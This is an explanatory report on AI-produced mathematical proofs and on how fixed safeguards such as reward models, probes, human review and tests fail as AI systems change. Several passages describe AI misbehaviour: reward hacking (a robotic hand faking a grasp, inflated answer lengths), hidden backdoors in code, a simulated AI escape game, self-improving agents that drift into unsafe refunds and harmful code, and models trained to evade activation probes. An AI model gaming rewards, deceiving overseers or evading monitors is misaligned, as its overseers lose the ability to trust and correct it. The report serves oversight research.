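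Mathematicians understood some of the material quickly. The paper on the zeta function also rules out Siegel zeroes, hypothetical exceptions that had troubled number theorists for decades. On 19 October, less than two weeks after the release, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, published a sketch of a proof that they don't exist. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, published the next day, Tao (2026) proposed a collaborative project to explore such arguments, using AI to support people's understanding rather than replace it.

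### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc.

For larger tables, both functions add up products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. These signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can calculate large determinants quickly. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. VP is the class of polynomials that are easy to calculate in this sense, and VNP contains VP and also includes the permanent.

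For over 40 years, nobody had proved that an m-by-m permanent needs more than about m² × log m operations. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, with about 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's proof has about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. The shared ideas are mild evidence of the convergence that some theorists expect between strong systems, though both companies' models had learned from much the same mathematical literature.

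Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, judged that the work goes far beyond earlier techniques and provides powerful new tools, but added that more research is needed to find out how widely they apply. He commented within days of the release, when nobody had yet read a whole proof. Faisal (2026) notes in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's researchers had helped to improve the presentation. The paper is therefore also an imperfect guide to how clearly the model writes on its own.

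### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes all have real part 1/2. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove it and a generalisation. On 20 November he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge set the general direction, but Claude supplied many technical steps in areas he had not yet mastered.

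Checking the proof took about a day. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel. An independently written kernel then checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results that the theorems rely on, and none of these checks found an error.

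Understanding the Riemann proof will take much longer. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted proofs from most to least digested by people. The first, about the Euler equations for fluids, is already readable. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations, follows a broadly clear strategy along an expected path but still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof is last, and a very early look suggested that it uses the full power of modern work in several areas of number theory.

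A very long machine-made proof can still use familiar ideas. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that it follows a 1995 exposition of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Formal proofs include steps that a mathematician would skip, and AI systems may also write longer code than necessary.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic soon shortened the Riemann proof, again using Claude. On 25 November they posted a rewritten version that proves exactly the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. A second edition, written to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, four times as many, so length is a poor measure of how hard a proof is to follow.

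Rubinstein also used three AI systems to write a guide for human readers. Version 2, dated two days after the announcement, has 265 pages. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to 13 assumptions stated in classical terms. It doesn't prove any of the 13 outright, so a reader can already follow part of the argument but has to rely on the Lean proof for the rest.

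In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari (2026), who blogs as Persiflage, welcomed the proof as a new dawn for mathematics and looked forward to learning about it as mathematicians come to understand it together. Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Interest is strong, though, and on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

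On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. A colleague had already spent months studying the draft. Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting the proof, Vakil added a note saying that readers had found problems with the help of AI models. Experts can struggle to check a very long proof even when a person wrote it for people to read.

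### Counterexamples and general proofs

An AI system could solve many problems without giving much insight if it mainly found counterexamples. A single number can be enough to refute a conjecture, and a reader may learn little else from it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tested this on the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 78 out of 372, or 21 per cent.

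Most of the AI results are therefore general proofs, which may contain methods that people can reuse. But the comparison only sorts results by type, and a general proof can be hard to learn from. A counterexample can also require a difficult argument. For example, showing that OpenAI's four-dimensional space refutes the Poincaré conjecture required a proof that its smooth structure differs from the standard one.

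### Are newer models' proofs harder to read?

The 2026 proofs show that people can confirm a result long before they understand it. But they do not establish that legibility falls as models improve, because nobody has compared proofs of the same theorem by successive versions of a model. Newer models also solve harder problems, and a proof of a harder theorem would probably be difficult to read whoever wrote it.

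The amount of editing also varies. For the earlier results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the model to turn its arguments into papers. By early September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking AI-generated arguments about fluid equations. Tao (2026) could then summarise the strategy in a few sentences, after Buckmaster had explained some of the main ideas to him by phone. It uses a method other mathematicians had developed, which builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, high-frequency corrections. The October papers were far more numerous, and OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the poor writing is due to the instructions.

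Most published reactions also concern famous theorems and come from a few specialists in the first days or weeks after a proof appears. A fairer test would be to give several versions of a model the same problem and instructions, then measure how long specialists take to reconstruct each argument and use it on a related problem. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations, partly because a proof is no longer good evidence that anyone understands the subject. Such credit would give more mathematicians a reason to make these proofs understandable.

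### Wireless chips designed by AI

Engineers face a similar problem with some AI-designed hardware. Wireless chips contain metal patterns that guide and shape high-frequency signals. Engineers usually build these patterns from standard shapes whose behaviour they know. Karahan, Liu and colleagues, in a 2024 study led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton, instead divided the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. A neural network predicted how any such pattern would affect a signal, and a search algorithm changed the pattern until the prediction matched the desired behaviour.

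A grid of 20 by 20 squares would allow 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰, and very few look like anything in an engineering textbook. The layouts the method produced looked almost random. Sengupta said that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better", and warned that the method produces some faulty designs that people have to correct.

Engineers can simulate such a chip, build it and measure its performance. These tests are weaker than a Lean proof because they cover only the conditions that someone thought to test. An engineer who understands a conventional circuit can often predict how it will behave outside those conditions, but it is much harder to do this for an unfamiliar pattern. The format adds to the problem because it allows any arrangement of squares, and the search selects only for performance. A search limited to standard components would produce more familiar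 layouts, though it might miss the best ones.

### Systems that write programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, introduced in 2023 by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, searches for short programs that construct a solution. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an evaluator runs each version and scores the result. People write the program's outline, and the model changes only the central part, which helps keep the code short.

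The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points in a grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points; the previous record was 496. Its output was a program that shows how to build the set, whereas a bare list of the points would have been easy to check but hard to learn from.

On a related problem, the researchers read one of FunSearch's programs and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates the same way. They then searched only for solutions with this symmetry and found better ones. This comes close to Michie's ultra-strong machine learning, because people used what the system had written to improve their own search.

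AlphaEvolve, a successor that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can modify much larger programs. It found a short formula for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Google preferred the formula to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read the code, debug it and predict what it will do. A neural network might have learned a similar rule, but engineers would have had to extract it from the weights.

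Even so, a system that writes code may produce results that explain very little. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known 1969 method needs when applied twice. It wrote a program to search for the answer, but the answer is a large table of coefficients. Anyone can confirm the answer by expanding the products, but the table doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

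## What happens to fixed safeguards when the system behind them improves

People can accept a system they don't fully understand if a reliable check catches its mistakes. How much drift matters in practice therefore depends largely on whether checks keep working. Every fixed safeguard relies on an assumption about how later versions of the system will behave.

| Safeguard | What stays fixed | What has to remain true |
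|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Human judgements of earlier outputs | The features people liked in those outputs still indicate a good one |
| Content filter | Rules, or a classifier that learned from known harmful text | New harmful text resembles the old |
| Concept probe | The weights that read a concept off the network's activations | The network still stores the concept in the same form |
| Human review | The reviewers' skill, time and guidelines | Reviewers can tell good work from bad in the time they have |
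| Test suite | The questions and the pass mark | A pass still predicts how the system behaves in use |

A check can fail through shift, when the system's behaviour moves outside the range of examples that developers built the check on. It can fail through exploitation, when training rewards the system for passing the check and the system learns behaviour that passes only because of the check's errors. It can also fail when the overseer, whether a person or another AI system, is outmatched and can no longer judge the work.

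An overseer who is outmatched by a system can, by definition, no longer understand its behaviour. Distribution shift and exploitation can defeat a check even when anyone could understand the behaviour being checked.

### Optimising against a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can trust a fixed reward model. Paying people to judge enough outputs would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true score. They used 100,000 of its comparisons to train and test smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models and recorded both the smaller models' scores and the true score.

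They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the rewards change the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score follows

best-of-n selection: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data.

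In best-of-n selection with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true score rises until d = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. It then falls back to zero at d = 10, where the chosen answers are no better than the original model's. In the experiments, the fixed reward model's own score eventually rose roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were steadily improving.

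These numbers are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n selection with up to 60,000 answers, where d is about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the second formula peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and returns to zero when d is about 12.

Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that some answers get a high score by luck, and picking the highest scores favours them. If the errors are simple random noise, this slows the improvement but can't reverse it. The second is that some answers are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and they attribute the decline mainly to this. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

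Exploitation therefore leads to shift, but lost legibility is not the cause. The failure happens even though the large model that stands in for people is by definition a perfect judge, however far training goes. A person would also easily notice that an answer is far too long.

The check did not fail any sooner with a more capable language model. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was almost the same for both. The comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for systems capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

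Developers cannot avoid overoptimization by removing the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

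More recent work asks how much improvement a given set of judgements can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true quality of each answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the average improvement cannot exceed

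σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The term with M is there because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only with the square root of ln N. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 10 per cent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

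Collecting more judgements of the original model's answers therefore helps only slowly. It is better to collect new judgements as the model changes, which *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes as common practice. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × ln k to the true score. In the example above, replacing the reward model once, halfway through, would raise the score at d = 12 from about zero to about 3.4. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

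*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared a frozen reward with one updated during training. The reward came from a classifier trained to distinguish expert answers from the model's. When the researchers froze the classifier, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the classifier came to score the model's answer higher than an expert's in about 92 per cent of random pairs. Refitting the classifier during training suppressed this shortcut, although the paper does not claim that refitting always produces better answers.

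Developers can also use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to human data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked like stopping training early. Training ended at a smaller divergence, but the true score at any given divergence was no better, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty helped Diplodocus because its results in Diplomacy depended on what human players expected. When results don't depend on human expectations, staying close to human data limits the damage from a bad reward model but also limits how much the system can improve.

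### Repairs to superhuman Go programs

In self-play, a Go program's opponent benefits from every mistake, so this training might remove the program's weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training adversaries, programs whose only purpose is to beat one frozen version of KataGo. Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early. After they gave KataGo a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

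They next trained an adversary against the patched program. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo sampled 4,096 continuations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best people. Against an unpatched KataGo with 10 million samples per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games, although it loses to amateurs.

KataGo misjudged large groups of its own stones that formed a ring. It usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the group. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time.

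People can therefore follow the mistake easily. Yet nobody seems to have predicted it, even though many players had used KataGo since 2019. It is also the reverse of what we would expect from drift, because the program lacked a concept that amateurs learn easily.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions of this kind. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that sampled only 32 continuations per move. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against the same version when it sampled 4,096 continuations per move.

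Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two more ambitious repairs. One repair alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in case the old design had caused the problem. The table shows how new adversaries did against each.

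| Repaired program | Samples per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table exploited some kind of ring. Another adversary used a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing, and beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 samples per move.

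The repairs worked against the attacks they were built for. After nine rounds, the program reliably beat all the earlier adversaries if it had enough search. But the new rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People hardly notice such differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against. The program had apparently learned to handle particular shapes rather than the general idea. Finding new attacks to train on also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

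The repairs made attacks harder. One new adversary was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the nine-round program. It beat that program in 81 per cent of games at 512 samples per move, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem.

These failures combine exploitation and shift, because an adversary searches for errors and finds them in positions unlike those used for the repair. The attacker improves while the repaired program stays the same, so the experiments don't show that stronger Go programs are easier to beat. Still, a test on one version can be a poor guide to another. When Wang and colleagues tried their adversaries on different KataGo checkpoints, an adversary that beat the latest version did badly against a much earlier one, and an adversary trained on that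 early version did badly against later ones.

### Overseers weaker than the system

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how an AI overseer's success depends on the difference in capability between it and its opponent. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

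Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating for each role, then related these ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the overseer.

| Game | Oversight succeeds | Who gains more from general capability |
|---|---|---|
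| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate appears to do much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which an overseer checks a slightly stronger model that then checks the next one, whenever such steps would help. The success rates fall further as the capability gap between the overseer and the system widens.

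The results apply to an overseer that stays fixed. In three of the games, overseers gain more from general capability than their opponents do, so developers who upgraded both together would improve oversight. Backdoor Code is the exception because more of the stronger models' faults worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working fault from a stronger model, so the decline in that game is poor evidence that the code became less legible.

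The games are also simplified. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. Better evidence that overseers can be outmatched comes from the small models that could not check stronger models' reasoning on graduate-level science questions.

People can also misjudge what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people giving feedback mistook this for grasping, so training reinforced it.

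Human review can also fail for lack of time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. It notes that an organisation able to understand the work may still skip the oversight because of cost or negligence. A reviewer with an hour to read a thousand pages may miss an error they would otherwise recognise easily.

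When overseers can't judge the work, they can sometimes check its outcome, as a proof checker does. Such a check ignores style, so a change in style doesn't affect it. But few tasks outside mathematics and games have such a clear outcome, and a system may learn to produce the outcome people measure instead of the one they want.

### Agents that improve themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that kept a record of past cases and customers' ratings. The agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was offering refunds that nobody should have approved. People who checked its logs could see why its behaviour had changed.

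Shao and colleagues studied agents that improve by retraining their model, adding to their memory, creating tools or reorganising their workflow. The safety of such agents often depends on a fixed safeguard, the original model's training to refuse harmful requests.

A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model initially refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of summarising strategies from ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4 per cent, although the model itself had not changed. It produced working harmful code for 20.6 per cent of requests, up from 0.6 per cent. In another experiment, an automatic search for a better coding workflow reduced the refusal rate from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent.

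The new workflow generated three solutions and combined them. The combining step tended to prefer the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. The workflow looked harmless, and people could read every step and still fail to predict this effect. This is a partial loss of legibility, but a test before release would reveal the effect.

Retrained models also became less safe, two of them gradually over 200 training steps. Their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The evidence on tools is harder to interpret because Shao and colleagues did not compare the same agents before and after. Agents created or used tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of test cases on average, but this may just reflect the models' usual poor handling of security.

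Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow raised the refusal rate from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent. Additional safety training increased one retrained model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

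The main cause is shift, since the agents' memories and workflows took them outside the conditions in which the original safety training had worked. The test suites still worked, and questions that the agents had passed at the start revealed the problem when the researchers asked them again. A developer who tested only at the start would have missed it.

### Probes carried over to later versions

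Developers increasingly use probes to detect harmful requests and other risks from a model's activations. Updating a model can change how it stores a concept, so a probe trained on the old version may give wrong results on the new one. Several studies from 2026 tested how often this happens.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update, and measured their AUC. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. When the model's weights were stored less precisely to save memory, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9 per cent of cases. After fine-tuning with small sets of added weights, it fell that much in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, and in about 14 per cent it ended up below 0.7.

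Probes for private information had large drops in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for probes for harmful requests and 8 per cent for a probe that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording.

Tsatsos (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: a chat model, and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's traces. On the main test set, the changes in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

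This was true even though the activations had clearly changed. In each model, Tsatsos drew an arrow from the average safe request to the average unsafe one, and found that it had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe measures position along one fixed direction, so if the arrow turns by 30 degrees and nothing else changes, the probe still captures cos 30°, or 87 per cent, of the distance between the two groups. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, somewhat more than the rotation alone would predict.

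The two studies disagree less than it seems. Tsatsos's main test set is the one Duan used for his most stable probe. Duan also read activations at the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that this difference could matter, because it found that probes carried over well when they read activations at the words of a text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer.

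A probe that carries over unchanged may not have been very good to begin with. On a second test set, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

Results for models still in training also vary. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the probes' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe from step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. That probe predicted whether the model would do well on a task, which may be easier to track than a specific safety concept.

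The most alarming figures come from a simulation in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which added artificial disturbances to the activations that a classifier used to detect toxic comments. A disturbance of 0.02, which the paper describes as a rotation of about 1 degree, reduced the AUC from 0.85 to 0.5. But the paper's formula for random noise applies 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, which adds up to a rotation of about 31 degrees. The simulated noise also differed for every input, which is far more damaging than the consistent rotation Tsatsos measured in real models.

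Their warning that a probe can be confident when it is wrong is more useful. A probe's confidence depends on how far an example lies from its dividing line, and a disturbance can move an example far onto the wrong side. In the simulation, average confidence fell by only 14 per cent, and 72 per cent of the errors were made with high confidence. A developer therefore needs labelled examples to find out whether a probe still works.

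Repairing a probe often takes little work. In Duan's experiments, new probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still in the models. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any labelled examples, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) used unlabelled text to transfer probes between different language models, and found that a simple type of probe with no settings to tune transferred at least as well as the more common type Duan used.

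These are failures of shift, and an updated probe can usually detect the concept as well as before. Exploitation can also occur if developers train a model against its own probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), such training moved the activations away from what a frozen probe could detect, but a newly fitted probe could still detect the harmful content. Probes that the researchers updated during training kept working, although some had rotated about 90 degrees by the end.

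### When developers and regulators require a new test

Many of these failures show up as soon as someone repeats the test, so the rules for when to repeat it matter. Early safety policies mostly based those rules on computing power. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI called for new evaluations whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) more than doubled. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to run an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2024 policy required one after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. All three companies have since revised their policies.

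These triggers were meant for tests of dangerous capabilities and are less suitable for other safeguards. The fine-tuning that spoiled Duan's probes took very little computing power, and Shao and colleagues' coding agent became less safe without any training at all. For probes and refusals, a change to the weights, memory, tools or workflow would be a better trigger.

A developer also has to decide what to test. *RADE* (2026) recommends running every update on a permanent set of requests, which makes versions comparable, and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. It measures the change between versions t and t + 1 as

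D = probability that the two versions treat a random request differently,

where the possible treatments include answering, refusing and passing the request to a person. If 30 of 1,000 requests get a different treatment, D is 0.03, and someone should look at those 30. The measure can't detect a worse answer if both versions answer, so the developer still has to check whether the answers are correct.

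The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial. However, a provider may need to repeat many of the tests just to find out whether a change affects compliance. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

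US rules for medical devices cover planned changes in more detail. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In its 2024 guidance on AI, the agency says the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if each update meets the plan's criteria. Other significant changes need a new review.

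Before retraining software that finds tumours in scans, a company could commit to a minimum detection rate on scans not used in training, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. This checks outcomes, so it would work even if doctors could not understand how the software reads a scan. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list of planned changes, and there is often no test as reliable as a biopsy for checking its answers.

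Anthropic has gone further than retesting and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. Misuse is mostly a separate problem from drift, since a request for help with a cyberattack can be clear to a human reader. But each request that a filter misses can do more harm when the model is more capable. A filter that was good enough for one model may therefore not be good enough for the next, even if it catches the same share of requests.
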